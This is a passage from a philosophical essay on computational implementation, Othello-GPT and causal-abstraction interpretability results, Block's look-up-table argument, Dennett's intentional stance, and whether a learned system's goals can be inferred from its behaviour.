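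This answer doesn't remove all the triviality. The exploding system is still logically possible, and it still meets Chalmers's definition. He thinks it shouldn't count, because it lacks the right causal structure, and suggests requiring a uniform mechanism behind each transition. But he admits he can't say exactly what this would mean. Every system also implements a trivial automaton with one state, and most implement many automata at once. Chalmers finds this harmless. An observer can choose which of these automata to talk about, as one can describe a car by its colour or its weight, but that choice doesn't affect which automata the system implements.

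The requirement of separate regions may also be too strict. A computer with virtual memory moves a stored value around its hardware as space becomes free, so the value has no fixed region, yet the computer surely has the organisation its programmers describe. Chalmers would like a looser condition but can't drop the requirement altogether, because if any global pattern could count as a component, the problems with single-label automata would return.

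Bishop, in *Counterfactuals cannot count* (2002), gives up Putnam's full conclusion and defends a weaker one, that over a limited period every open system implements the trace of an automaton as it executes a program. Chalmers can grant something close to this. They disagree about whether it matters what a system would have done in other circumstances. Chalmers himself mentions Tim Maudlin's argument that it might not matter for consciousness. If someone cut a connection in a part of the brain that happened to be idle, many of the brain's unused possibilities would disappear, but it seems odd that this should change what the person is feeling.

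Chalmers's side is much easier to defend for reasoning. Suppose someone labels the rock's states so that it "adds" 2 and 3 and gets 5. If the problem had been 2 and 4, the rock would have done the same thing, and that person would have had to change the labels to get 6, so the person did the adding. Goals are similar, since a system pursuing an outcome would have acted differently if the obstacles had been different.

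### Finding a board in a neural network

To find the functional organisation of a learned system, researchers have to decide which activations to match with which states. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) made an influential early attempt in *Emergent World Representations*. They trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, only to predict the next move in the board game Othello. Two players place black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board, and each move must trap some of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. The model's input was the names of the squares played, in order, with no board or rules. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training.

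A person following such a list would probably picture the board. To find out whether the model kept track of it, the researchers used a probe, a separate program trained to predict each square's contents (black, white or empty) from the model's activations. A linear probe can only compute weighted sums of the activations, while a non-linear probe, here a small neural network, can combine them in more complicated ways. The lowest error rates at any layer were as follows.

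| Training of the model | Linear probe | Non-linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Random legal games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

The top row matters as much as the 1.7% because it shows that the same kind of probe did badly on the untrained network. Training must therefore have made the board much easier to read from the activations. Without this comparison, the 1.7% might only mean that the probe was powerful enough to work out the board for itself from a list of moves preserved in the activations.

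Even so, the model might not use the information the probe detects. Tree rings carry information about a tree's age, but the tree doesn't use it. Goldstein and Levinstein therefore treat carrying information and affecting behaviour as separate conditions on representation, and testing the second requires a different experiment.

Li and colleagues changed the activations midway through the model's calculation until the probe's output showed a board with one square altered, for example from white to black. Then they let the calculation continue. The next layer tended to restore the original square, so they repeated the change through five successive layers. If the model used the board, it should now have predicted the moves legal on the altered board.

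The model's predictions nearly always matched the legal moves on the altered board. The researchers counted each legal move that the model missed and each illegal one that it included. Over 1,000 cases, it averaged 0.12 errors per case, while its original predictions would have averaged 2.68 on the altered boards. In another 1,000 cases, the researchers chose boards that no legal game could produce, and the average was 0.06, compared with 2.59. These boards are a good test of Chalmers's requirement because they could not have appeared in the model's training. Its predictions for them still followed the rules.

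Later work supports the claim that the model represents the board. *Emergent World Representations* had reported that the representation was essentially non-linear. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), which uses the same trained model, reports linear ones. Both can be right if their probes test for different things. A linear probe could easily read whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, but fail to combine that with the player's colour to determine whether the disc is black. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, tested seven language models and concluded that all of them learned the board layout, with up to 99% accuracy in what they call unsupervised grounding.

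### Matching any network to any algorithm

A researcher who finds a variable in a network often also wants to say which algorithm the network follows. A common standard for this is causal abstraction. The researcher writes down an algorithm, finds a map from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables, and checks whether changing the activations has the same effect as changing the corresponding variables.

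For example, suppose a network receives four items and must output "yes" if both the first pair and the last pair match or if neither does, and "no" otherwise. A simple algorithm would check each pair and then compare the results. Researchers can give the network an input in which both pairs match, so the correct answer is yes, and then replace the activations that supposedly represent "the first pair matches" with those from an input in which the first pair doesn't match. According to the algorithm, the answer should now be no. Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of such swaps after which the network gives the same answer as the algorithm.

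This standard seems demanding, because it tests causes and includes combinations that never occurred together. But Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the map can be any one-to-one function at each layer, then any algorithm for a task passes the test for any network that does the task. They assume that:

- the possible inputs form a countable set, as all finite texts do;
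- no two inputs produce the same activations at any layer;
- at every layer, some activations would lead to each possible output;
- the network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's steps;
- the network gives the right answers.

Under the second assumption, each input produces distinct activations, so the activations record the input, much like the lazy machine's tape. A complicated enough map can recover the input from them, compute what the algorithm would do with it, and send the result to whatever activations make the network give that answer. The map then performs the algorithm's computation, just as the person labelling the rock did the adding.

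Chalmers's condition of separate regions would block this if each variable had to have its own group of neurons. But there is good evidence that networks often spread one piece of information over many neurons and use one neuron for several pieces. Many researchers therefore allow linear maps, which can pick out directions that span several neurons but can't do much computing of their own. This is a compromise between the strict requirement and no requirement, and it works only if the network stores the information linearly.

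The experiments suggest that this is a practical problem. Sutter and colleagues trained a small network on the matching-pairs task. With linear maps, the fit to the algorithm became much worse in the third layer, which would normally suggest that the network handles the pairs in earlier layers. With non-linear maps, the fit was nearly perfect in every layer, so it no longer indicated where the network handles them. The most complex map they tried also reached over 80% accuracy on an untrained network with random weights.

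The next experiment used language models from the Pythia family, with between 31 million and 410 million weights. Given a sentence in which Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, the model has to predict "Juana". The proposed algorithm tracks the order of the names. Only the models with 160 million weights or more learned the task, but the non-linear maps reached 100% accuracy on untrained models of every size. So a network could pass this test without giving the right answers. With linear maps, the largest model came close to a perfect fit only once it was fully trained, and the fit improved roughly in step with the model's performance on the task.

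These results have limits. One of the algorithms for the first task, which copies the first item and does everything else in one step, never scored much above 50% with any map. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their maps weren't powerful enough. The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone can find it from a limited number of examples. A map trained on sentences with some names also failed on sentences with others. A map that had found the network's own way of tracking the order of names should have done better, so testing on new material is one way to catch a bad map. Restricting maps to linear functions is another, but it is imperfect, because even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task. Sutter and colleagues say they have no principled way to decide how complex a map may be.

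The Othello-GPT result holds up fairly well against this objection, even though its 1.7% error rate also came from a non-linear probe. Sutter and colleagues trained their maps to make the swaps produce the right outputs, whereas Li and colleagues trained their probe only to read the board. The probe had no training in which moves should follow from an altered board, so its success in changing the model's moves was separate evidence.

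### Block's look-up table

Block argues in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that whether a system is intelligent depends on its inner states as well as on what it can do. He starts from Alan Turing's test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Since judges can be gullible or prejudiced, Block replaces the test with a better behavioural account, which defines intelligence (in the sense of having thought or reason at all) as the capacity to respond sensibly to any series of remarks. Paralysed people and people pretending to be stupid still have this capacity. It is also hard to see how anyone could fake it perfectly, because that would seem to take intelligence.

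Block then describes a machine that does fake it. A large team of programmers lists every conversation that two people could type in an hour in which one party's remarks are all sensible. To decide what is sensible, they might imagine how Block's Aunt Bertha would reply. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations on the list that start with it, picks one at random, and types its second sentence. When the judge answers, the machine finds the conversations that start with the three sentences typed so far, picks one, and types its fourth sentence. It continues this way for an hour.

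His argument has two premises:

1. The machine has the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone types.
2. The machine has no intelligence.

This capacity therefore isn't sufficient for intelligence, and whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what goes on inside the system. Block calls the second claim psychologism.

Block says that the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun and put it on the list. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and holds his own by copying each one's moves against the other. His view doesn't depend on clever people having written the list, though. He says the machine would be just as stupid if it had come together by a cosmic accident, because all it does is search and copy. He also doesn't think that a system must work as we do in order to think.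 He says Martians with quite different mental processes could be as intelligent as we are, as long as those processes were rich enough, but he admits that he can't say what this richness consists in.

The obvious reply is that nobody could build such a machine. Suppose that people use only 10,000 different words and that a conversation is just 100 words long, which is less than a minute of speech. There are then 10,000<sup>100</sup>, or 10<sup>400</sup>, possible sequences. Even if only one in 10<sup>100</sup> made sense, 10<sup>300</sup> would remain, while the observable universe contains roughly 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. Block considers an estimate of 10<sup>1500</sup> for a full hour.

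He answers that the machine only has to be logically possible. The behavioural account is meant to tell us what intelligence is, and if it is correct, nothing unintelligent could have the capacity, whatever the laws of physics. He adds that the machine might even be physically possible. If matter were infinitely divisible, there would be no limit to how much one could store in a small space. He also suggests ways to reduce the storage needed, such as using Basic English, which has only 850 words. That helps very little, as 850<sup>100</sup> is still about 10<sup>293</sup>.

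Block's answer succeeds against the claim that sensible behaviour is sufficient for intelligence, but it doesn't show that such behaviour is poor evidence of intelligence. If no look-up table of this size can exist in our universe, any actual system that can talk sensibly for an hour on any subject is doing something other than looking up whole conversations. We can therefore infer a little about its internal workings from its behaviour.

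Dennett, who gives behaviour more weight than Block does, proposed the further condition that an intelligent system must respond sensibly without an exponential explosion of search. Block replies that this concedes his point, since it is a condition on what happens inside the system. He also thinks that it won't work. If the system only has to put off the explosion for long enough, some version of his machine might qualify, and if it has to avoid the explosion altogether, human beings might not. A later article, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, attacks the argument more directly. It claims that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes, and so denies that the machine really talks like an intelligent person. Block anticipates some complaints of this kind. To the complaint that the machine can't discuss today's news, he replies that Robinson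 Crusoe couldn't either, and to the complaint that it would run out of lines after an hour, he replies that people can't talk forever.

Functionalists can accept both of Block's premises, because the machine behaves like a thinker without being organised like one. Its only changing state is its place on the list, which depends on the conversation so far and is therefore another tape of past inputs. Chalmers worries that on the single-label account the machine might implement every automaton with the right behaviour. On his stricter account it doesn't, because a place on a list isn't a set of separate parts that affect one another.

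Block also imagines a smaller, more realistic version of the machine, a hybrid with a modest stock of conversations and a bag of tricks for everything else. The tricks could be like those of the program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s to imitate a psychiatrist, which picked out key words and turned the user's remarks into questions. A few good conversations can't rule out such a hybrid, but it helps to test a system on material it can't have stored. Li and colleagues did this with Othello-GPT by retraining it on 20 million games, none of which opened with the move C5, so that a quarter of all possible games was missing. On test games that were not in its training data, its top prediction was illegal only 0.02% of the time. Some of the same positions can arise from other openings, so it may have been trained on games that reached them. But it was trained only on lists of moves, and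 the lists in the test were new.

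## Goals and beliefs under the intentional stance

Li and colleagues had to read and change Othello-GPT's activations to find out whether it kept track of the board. Someone playing against a chess computer often predicts its next move without examining its internals, by asking what it wants and what it has noticed. Dennett built a theory of belief and desire on the success of such predictions.

### Three ways to predict a chess move

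*Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) describes three strategies, or "stances", for predicting what a chess computer will do. We can try all three on one position. Chess players name squares by column (a to h) and row (1 to 8). The computer has the black pieces: a king on g8, a rook on e8 and pawns on f7, g7 and h7. White has a king on g1, pawns on f2, g2 and h2, and a rook that has just moved to a7. It is Black's turn, and one of its twenty legal moves, rook to e1, is checkmate, because the rook attacks along row 1 and White's own pawns keep the king from escaping.

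Someone who takes the physical stance works out the computer's exact physical state and uses the laws of physics to trace the electrical signals through to the move it displays. Dennett calls this "a pointless and herculean labor," though he says it would work in principle. The physical stance is also the only one from which someone can predict breakdowns, such as what the computer will do with flood water in it.

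From the design stance, one predicts the computer's move from its program and ignores the electricity. Suppose the program lists the legal moves, checks White's replies to each, and gives the top score to any move that leaves White in check with no reply. A patient person can work through the twenty moves by hand and find that the program will choose rook to e1. The prediction is reliable as long as the machine doesn't break down. But by 1971 the best chess programs were already too complicated for even their designers to predict this way.

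Predicting the move from the intentional stance takes a few seconds. We treat the computer as wanting to checkmate White and as knowing the rules and where the pieces are. Rook to e1 is checkmate, so we predict that it will play rook to e1. This prediction assumes that the machine is working and also that the program is good. If a bug made the program overlook moves to the bottom row, the intentional stance would give the wrong answer and the design stance the right one.

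Most chess positions have several reasonable moves, so the intentional stance usually can't predict exactly which one a player will make. Dennett (1991) estimates in *Real Patterns* that the stance can usually rule out about ninety percent of the legal moves.

### Working out what something believes and wants

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, gives the procedure in four steps:

1. Decide to treat the object as a rational agent.
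2. Work out what beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose.
3. Work out what desires it ought to have, on the same grounds.
4. Predict that it will act to further its goals in the light of its beliefs.

Suppose a mouse sees a cat on its left and some cheese on its right. It ought to believe that both are there, since it can see them, and it ought to want to eat and to stay alive, so it will go right.

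Working out what a system "ought" to believe or want requires some rules. For beliefs, the main rule is to credit a system with every truth that matters to its interests and that its experience has made available. A person in a lecture room knows where the door is. She probably doesn't know the ratio of people in spectacles to people in trousers, though she could easily count. False beliefs require a special explanation, which Dennett thinks will consist mostly of true beliefs. For example, someone might believe a falsehood because he believes, correctly, that Jones told it to him and that Jones is pretty clever.

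To attribute desires, one starts with familiar ones, including survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain, then adds desires for whatever the system believes will help it get these things. Language allows far more specific desires, such as the desire for a two-egg mushroom omelette and half a bottle of lightly chilled white Burgundy. Nobody could attribute that desire to a creature that can't talk.

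Inferring beliefs from behavior requires assumptions about desires, and vice versa. To guess that a man standing under a tree believes it is raining, we have to assume that he wants to stay dry, and to guess that he wants to stay dry, we have to assume that he thinks the tree will shelter him. Dennett avoids this circularity by assuming that people and animals mostly have the beliefs and desires they ought to have, because evolution would have weeded out creatures that didn't.

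### When a pattern is real

Predictions can come true by luck, and a clever interpreter can make almost any behaviour look rational afterwards. Dennett thinks the intentional stance succeeds because it picks up a real pattern in behaviour. He explains what he means by "real" with six pictures, each made of ten rows of ninety dots. A program prints ten black dots, then ten white ones, and so on along each row, which produces five black bars, but it gets some dots wrong at random. The error rate ranges from 1% in the clearest picture to 50% in the worst, where nobody can see any bars.

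To send someone a picture, one could send all 900 dots, at one bit each. Or one could send the rule for the bars and a list of the dots that break it. On Dennett's test, a pattern is real if some description of this kind is shorter than the dot-by-dot version, whether or not anyone has thought of it. He doesn't calculate the lengths, but they follow from standard information theory. If each dot has a chance *p* of breaking the rule, an efficient list of the exceptions needs on average about

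900 × [−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)] bits.

| Dots that break the rule | Bits needed for the exceptions | Bits saved, before adding the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 73 | 827 |
| 10% | 422 | 478 |
| 25% | 730 | 170 |
| 33% | 823 | 77 |
| 50% | 900 | 0 |

Stating the rule takes a fixed number of extra bits. So at 50%, the description is slightly longer than the picture itself, and by this test the picture contains no bars, even though the same program printed it.

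Often we care only how many mistakes to expect, not which dots are wrong. In those cases, Dennett asks whether someone could get rich by betting on the pattern. Suppose a gambler bets a dollar at even odds on each dot of a 900-dot picture with 25% errors, always betting that the dot fits the bars. She should win about 675 bets and lose about 225, which leaves her about $450 ahead. She can tolerate the errors because she knows how often to expect them and can turn down odds that don't allow for them. Astrologers also have an elaborate system of patterns, but Dennett remarks that nobody has got rich by betting on it, though people have by selling it to others.

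Predictive usefulness also separates a chess computer from Putnam's rock. We have to work out the rock's physical state before we can know which label comes next, so the label doesn't help us predict what the rock will do.

Dennett's next example comes from the Game of Life, a grid of cells invented by the mathematician John Conway. Each cell has eight neighbours, counting diagonals. At each step, a cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three comes on or stays on, and every other cell goes off. These rules are the grid's entire physics. Yet some groups of cells glide across the grid, others destroy the gliders, and with enough of them one could build a computer that plays chess. Someone who recognised that the computer was playing chess could work out its likely next move in her head. To get the same answer from the physics, she would have to update a few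 trillion cells through a few hundred thousand steps.

This example doesn't quite fit the test as Dennett states it. The rule and the starting position already determine everything that happens on the grid, so the full record can be shortened without describing it in terms of chess. The chess description instead reduces the information and calculation needed for prediction. A person who knew only the position on the chessboard, and nothing about the trillions of cells, could still make a good guess about what happens next. So the test seems to need a slightly different form: a description picks out a real pattern if it predicts well, at a known error rate, from much less information or with much less calculation than the full details would require.

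### Neither fictions nor mere behaviour

Philosophers often read Dennett as an instrumentalist, for whom beliefs are just useful fictions, or as a behaviourist, for whom they are just patterns of stimulus and response. His own writing gives these readings some support. In 1971 he wrote that doubts about whether the chess computer really has beliefs are misplaced, since his definition means only that attributing beliefs to it helps to predict it. Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, an essay from the early 1980s, quotes other passages in which Dennett calls everyday psychology "instrumentalistic" and compares beliefs to "idealized fictions".

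*True Believers* makes the stronger claim that any system whose behaviour the stance predicts reliably and in detail is a believer "in the fullest sense of the word". Dennett says we are free to adopt the stance or not, but whether it works is a perfectly objective fact. He admits that he had sometimes suggested otherwise. Ten years later, he calls his position mild realism and compares beliefs to centres of gravity. Taking a lorry apart will not reveal its centre of gravity, but the lorry will tip over on a bend if its centre of gravity is too high.

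Reading Dennett as a behaviourist is harder to excuse, because *Intentional Systems* argues against B. F. Skinner, the best-known behaviourist. Skinner wanted laws that linked stimuli to bodily movements without mentioning beliefs or desires. Dennett imagines a mouse that has learned to take exactly four steps and press a bar with its nose to get food. If the mouse had learned only those movements and someone moved the bar an inch further away, it would take four steps and jab its nose into the air. People expect it to take a fifth step because they assume it wants the food.

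Dennett thinks the inside of a system is relevant too. In *What are large language models doing?*, Frankish (2024) calls interpretationist theories like Dennett's "shallow" because they treat a belief as a disposition of the whole system. The disposition must have some internal basis, but that basis could take many forms. Dennett expects that some version of Fodor's hypothesis, on which the brain stores beliefs in something like sentences, will turn out to be right. He objects only to treating it as obvious, since he thinks the pattern in behaviour would be real even if nothing in the brain had a matching structure.

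### Thermostats, and Martians who don't need psychology

A thermostat turns off the boiler when it "believes" that the room is warm enough. Many people think that a theory on which this is literally true attributes belief too readily. Dennett accepts that a thermostat has beliefs but denies that a lectern does. One could say that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, which correctly predicts that it will not move. Dennett rejects this description because we already knew the lectern would not move and made up the beliefs to fit.

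The thermostat's beliefs are minimal. It has no concept of heat or boilers, and with different connections it would regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. Frankish's rule is to attribute no richer content than prediction requires, so the thermostat believes only that something is too something. Engineers could add an eye that can spot shivering people, enough geography to infer that Winnipeg is cold in December, and the ability to shop around for fuel. With each addition, the device would become harder to use for anything but heating rooms, and it would make more sense to say that its states are about heat. Dennett says there is "no magic moment" at which real representation begins.

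This is a fair account of how one gets from thermostats to people, but it doesn't give us much reason to start with thermostats. Saying that a thermostat wants the room at 20 degrees and thinks it is colder predicts nothing beyond what we already know from "it switches on below 20 degrees". *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes that an explanation in terms of beliefs and desires should unify behaviour that no single mechanical explanation unifies. An animal's search for food meets this condition, because it takes many forms, prompted by different sights and smells, and no one chemical process covers all and only those episodes. The thermostat fails it, since a single mechanism explains everything it does. Dennett could adopt this condition without changing much of his view, though he would also have to give up some of his other examples, such as lightning that "wants" to find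 the best way to the ground.

The philosopher Robert Nozick raised a different objection. Suppose Martians are such good physicists that they can predict everything we do by calculating where our particles will go. They would no more need to attribute beliefs to us than an engineer needs to attribute them to a thermostat. If we count as believers only for observers who need the intentional stance, then whether we have beliefs seems to depend on who is observing us.

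Dennett replies that the Martians would be missing something real. Say they watch a stockbroker order 500 shares in General Motors and predict every movement of his fingers on the telephone. He could have placed the order with countless other movements, or somebody else could have placed it, and the effect on the market would have been about the same. The Martians haven't noticed what all these ways of placing the order have in common.

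He also imagines a prediction contest between a Martian and a human, who both hear Mrs. Gardner answer the phone and tell her husband to pick up some wine on his way home with the boss. The human predicts that within an hour a car will stop outside and two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian gets the same result only by tracking the car through every junction, and can't see how the human predicted this from so little information.

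The reply works if the Martians never group events in this way. A thorough Martian could also calculate what would have happened if the broker had used a different phone or his colleague had called instead, and might eventually notice that all the orders have similar effects. But he would then have discovered the pattern, which supports Dennett's claim that it was there to discover.

### People who get their sums wrong

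The stance starts from the assumption that a system is rational, but people often aren't. Stich describes a boy at a lemonade stand who gives him two cents too little in change. He concludes that the boy isn't very good at sums yet, rather than that the boy thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents or wants to cheat. But an ideally rational agent doesn't make arithmetic mistakes, so anyone who could attribute only ideally rational beliefs couldn't explain the boy's error this way.

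Another of Stich's characters, a safety engineer called Oscar, lets an operation go ahead and the factory explodes. His data logically implied the danger, but nobody could have known this until a mathematician proved the relevant theorem six months later. A perfectly rational agent believes everything that follows from its beliefs, so it would have seen the danger. We excuse Oscar because we don't expect him to be that kind of agent.

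In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett compared reasoning to chess. Weak players who make three illegal moves per game without noticing are playing ordinary chess badly, not a variant that allows three illegal moves. Similarly, rationality remains the standard for belief even though everyone falls short of it. Stich also quotes a later passage in which Dennett grants that we learn a good deal about each other's failings from experience, but insists that we add this knowledge to a framework that assumes rationality.

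Stich would rather drop the ideal. He thinks we attribute beliefs by comparing other people with ourselves. We can easily describe mistakes that we might make ourselves, and we can't tell what someone believes only when their reasoning is very unlike ours. He also doubts that evolution guarantees true beliefs. An animal that gets sick once and then avoids all similar food will have many false beliefs about what is poisonous, but it may live longer.

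The idea of a pattern with a known error rate gives Dennett a better answer than the comparison with chess. If the boy usually gives the right change, an occasional slip is noise. If he always forgets to carry the one, someone who knows this can predict his mistakes too, and will still describe him as wanting to give the right change and believing that he has. This answer does not require an ideal of perfect rationality. A system only has to be rational enough for attributions of belief to be useful, which is much of what Stich wanted.

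Another of Stich's examples is harder to answer. Dennett had conceded that if some "people" turned out to be puppets remotely controlled by Martians, we would no longer regard them as believers. Yet their behaviour would be just as predictable as before. One could reply that the beliefs are real but belong to the Martians. But we would have to investigate what causes the puppets' behaviour to find that out, so successful prediction alone doesn't settle whose beliefs they are.

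### Two good interpretations of one person

Dennett imagines two observers, Brown and Jones, who each have a theory of what a woman, Ella, believes and wants. Both predict her behaviour well and treat some errors as noise. Then Brown predicts that she will kill herself, and Jones disagrees. If she does, Jones can treat it as noise, just as Brown did when he got her dinner order wrong. Over the years, the two theories might predict equally well but disagree about which parts of Ella's behaviour are noise.

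In such a case, Dennett says, there may be no further fact about which theory gives Ella's real beliefs. He still denies that beliefs are a matter of taste, because both patterns are really there, as anyone can confirm by checking how the bets turned out. Many interpretations are also plainly wrong. For example, someone who can save his theory only by claiming that Ella mistook the bullets for chocolates in foil should give it up.

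Dennett also thinks that such ties will rarely arise with people. He borrows McCarthy's comparison with coded messages, where the longer the message is, the less likely it is that two unrelated decodings will both make sense. People produce a great deal of behaviour, so two unrelated interpretations of a person are unlikely to both fit. The comparison gives less reason to expect ties to be rare for a simple system, or one that someone has observed for only an hour.

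Many readers will still feel that Ella either intended to kill herself or didn't. A representationalist can say that the answer is in her brain. Dennett allows that evidence from the last few seconds would favour Brown's prediction, but he thinks that anyone who looks at this level of detail has switched to the design or physical stance. In his view, that evidence wouldn't show that Brown's theory had been the better guide to Ella all along. This is probably the hardest part of his position to accept, because it leaves unanswered a question that matters deeply to Ella's family.

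### Prediction and explanation

Dennett predicts that if he asked a thousand American mathematicians what seven times five is, more than nine hundred would say thirty-five. He would make the same prediction about mathematicians from Mars. Neither prediction shows how the mathematicians do multiplication, so critics object that the intentional stance predicts behaviour without explaining it.

Dennett largely agrees. He calls intentional theory "vacuous as psychology" because it takes for granted the intelligence that psychologists are trying to explain. A scientist who says that one part of the brain sends a message to another assumes that something in the brain can read messages. Dennett calls this a loan of intelligence, which she repays when she describes a mechanism that does the job without understanding anything.

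The intentional stance does better at explaining particular actions. Dennett compares two restaurants, one in New York and one in Tokyo, each with a "Free Lunch" sign in English in its window. The sign will draw a bigger crowd in New York, because more people there will come to believe that lunch is free. Changing the colour of the letters would make less difference than changing what they mean. Scientists normally test for a cause by varying one thing and seeing whether another changes, and here varying what people believe changes what they do.

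Cummins's chess programs, which all bring their queen out early for different reasons, show a limit of explaining behaviour by goals. Saying "It wants to get its queen out early" predicts how each program plays against good players equally well. But one program does this only because good players exploit its poor tactics, so it might not do it against beginners. Games against a wider range of opponents would therefore show that the programs behave differently, and an interpreter who had seen them play only good players would have been wrong about this program's goal.

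### Davidson's stricter test

Donald Davidson also thought that to have beliefs is to be interpretable as having them, but he set a much higher standard. He argued that beliefs come only in large networks. For a dog barking up an oak to believe that the cat is in the tree, in his view, it would need many other beliefs about trees, such as that they are plants, that they grow and that they can burn. Without such beliefs, Davidson thought, nothing would make its belief a belief about a tree rather than just a tall thing.

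He also held that a believer must understand that beliefs can be false, and that a creature gains this understanding only by communicating with others about a world they share. If he is right, only creatures with language have beliefs, so the mouse, the clam and the chess computer have none.

Dennett accepts part of this. On his account, a thermostat could come to have beliefs about heat by gaining more and more connections, so he too requires a network. He also thinks language makes very specific beliefs and desires possible. But he doesn't think a creature needs the concept of a mistake to correct one. If a dog runs to where it saw a ball land, finds nothing and starts searching, it has changed its plans in response to new information, and we can predict its behavior on that basis. Davidson would say that we are describing the dog's habits in terms borrowed from human thought. They disagree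 about how closely a state must resemble human belief to count as belief. Both expect the dog to do the same thing, so further observation of dogs is unlikely to settle the matter.

### The universe as an agent

Even the first steps of Dennett's procedure are hard to apply to the universe as a whole. We attribute beliefs according to what a system has had the chance to learn about its surroundings, and the universe has no surroundings. We attribute basic desires according to what a system needs to survive, and nothing threatens the universe from outside.

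Someone could skip the procedure and look for a goal that fits the universe's behaviour. Saying that the universe wants to obey the laws of physics doesn't help us predict it because, as with the lectern, we must already know the laws to know what it will do next. Saying that it wants disorder to increase adds nothing to the physical law that disorder tends to increase, which is just as brief. Some laws even sound like goals. Light travelling from air into water bends so that it takes the quickest route between two points, as if it wanted to save time. But the physicist's equation gives the same route with the same amount of work, so attributing this goal to light doesn't improve the prediction.

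Goff's cosmic agent, which wants there to be intelligent life, does a little better, because it fits the fine-tuning of physics. But physicists had measured the finely tuned constants before anyone offered the agent as an explanation, so no one used it to predict them. Our own existence already lets us predict that any constants physicists measure in future will also permit life, without supposing that anyone wanted us here. And since Goff's universe has had to act within the laws of physics since its first moment, knowing what it wants doesn't improve our predictions about next week.

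The fact that physics covers everything doesn't rule out the universe as a whole being an intentional system. One rule covers everything in the Game of Life too, but a chess player there would still be far easier to predict by asking what it wants. The same is true of Mrs. Gardner's husband, whose particles obey the laws of physics. If the universe were an intentional system in this sense, someone who knew its aims could predict it well without doing most of the physics. Nobody has found a way to do this. A cosmic mind could still have aims that make no difference to anything we could predict, but the intentional stance gives us no reason to think that it does.

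## Testing whether a learned system has a goal

A test for goals has to exclude any goal that fits everything a system does but doesn't help predict what it will do. For example, everything the universe does fits the goal of obeying the laws of physics, but attributing that goal to the universe doesn't help anyone predict what will happen. Anyone can find an equally empty goal for a neural network, or for a robot that only twitches.

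### A goal for every behaviour

Researchers often represent a goal as a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for more desired ones. A system's policy is the rule that fixes which action it takes after each possible history, where a history is everything that has happened so far. For any policy at all, we can write down this utility function:

U(*h*, *a*) = 1 if the policy takes action *a* after history *h*, and 0 otherwise.

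The system earns 1 at every step by doing what it would do anyway, and nothing it could do instead would earn more. Suppose a robot twitches left, left, right and then breaks down. Its utility function gives 1 to a left twitch at the start, 1 to a second left twitch after the first, and so on, including 1 for breaking down at exactly that moment. The robot is then a perfect maximiser. (If a system could earn more by acting differently and so running for longer, we can set its utility to 0 for good after its first departure from the policy.)

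So we learn nothing about a system from the fact that it maximises some utility function. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* follows the AI researcher Rohin Shah in concluding that coherence, in this sense, doesn't imply goal-directed behaviour. We need to know the robot's next twitch before we can say what it wants, just as we need to know the states of Putnam's rock before we can label them.

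Two obvious ways to exclude such functions are to penalise complicated ones and to prevent utility from depending directly on the system's own actions. If a chess program's utility may depend only on the result of the game, a program that moves at random no longer maximises any utility function except one that gives every result the same value.

### Wanting something and planning badly

A penalty for complexity is not enough to identify a system's goal if the system might also be irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, model a person as a reward function, which records what the person wants, and a "planner", which turns those wants into a policy and contains all of the person's rationality and biases. Observers see only the resulting behaviour, which different combinations of the two can produce. For example,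 Stich's boy at the lemonade stand, who gives too little change, may be bad at sums, or he may be good at them and want to cheat.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner maps that reward function to that policy. This is true because one possible planner ignores the reward function and always produces that policy. So even knowing what a person would do in every possible situation would not be enough to rule out any reward function.

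It is natural to prefer the simplest pair that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair, and find three very simple pairs for any policy:

- a planner that ignores rewards, with a reward of zero for everything;
- a planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does, which is the trivial utility function again;
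- a planner that always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for whatever the policy does.

Any pair that fits must contain at least roughly as much information as the policy, because applying the planner to the reward function yields the policy. These three add almost nothing to that minimum. The pair we would find reasonable probably adds a lot, since it has to record how a person goes wrong and by how much. For example, an irrelevant number can influence what people will pay for goods, and the effect seems larger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the reasonable pair adds this much information, but they do not prove it.

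We also can't use simplicity to tell a goal from its opposite. Suppose a chess player wants to win and chooses her moves well. We could instead describe her as wanting to lose and choosing the moves that serve that aim worst. Both descriptions fit the same moves, and the second is hardly longer.

The results depend on the programming language, because the reasonable pair could have the shortest program in a contrived language. Armstrong and Mindermann restrict their claims to "reasonable" languages, a term with no settled definition. They conclude that observers need assumptions about what people tend to want and what counts as roughly rational, and that behaviour alone can't supply these. People often agree about each other's aims, so they must already share some of these assumptions. Dennett's rule that a system mostly has the desires it ought to have is an assumption of this kind. He appeals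 to evolution, but for a neural network one might appeal to training instead and assume that the network wants what its trainers rewarded.

### Agents against devices

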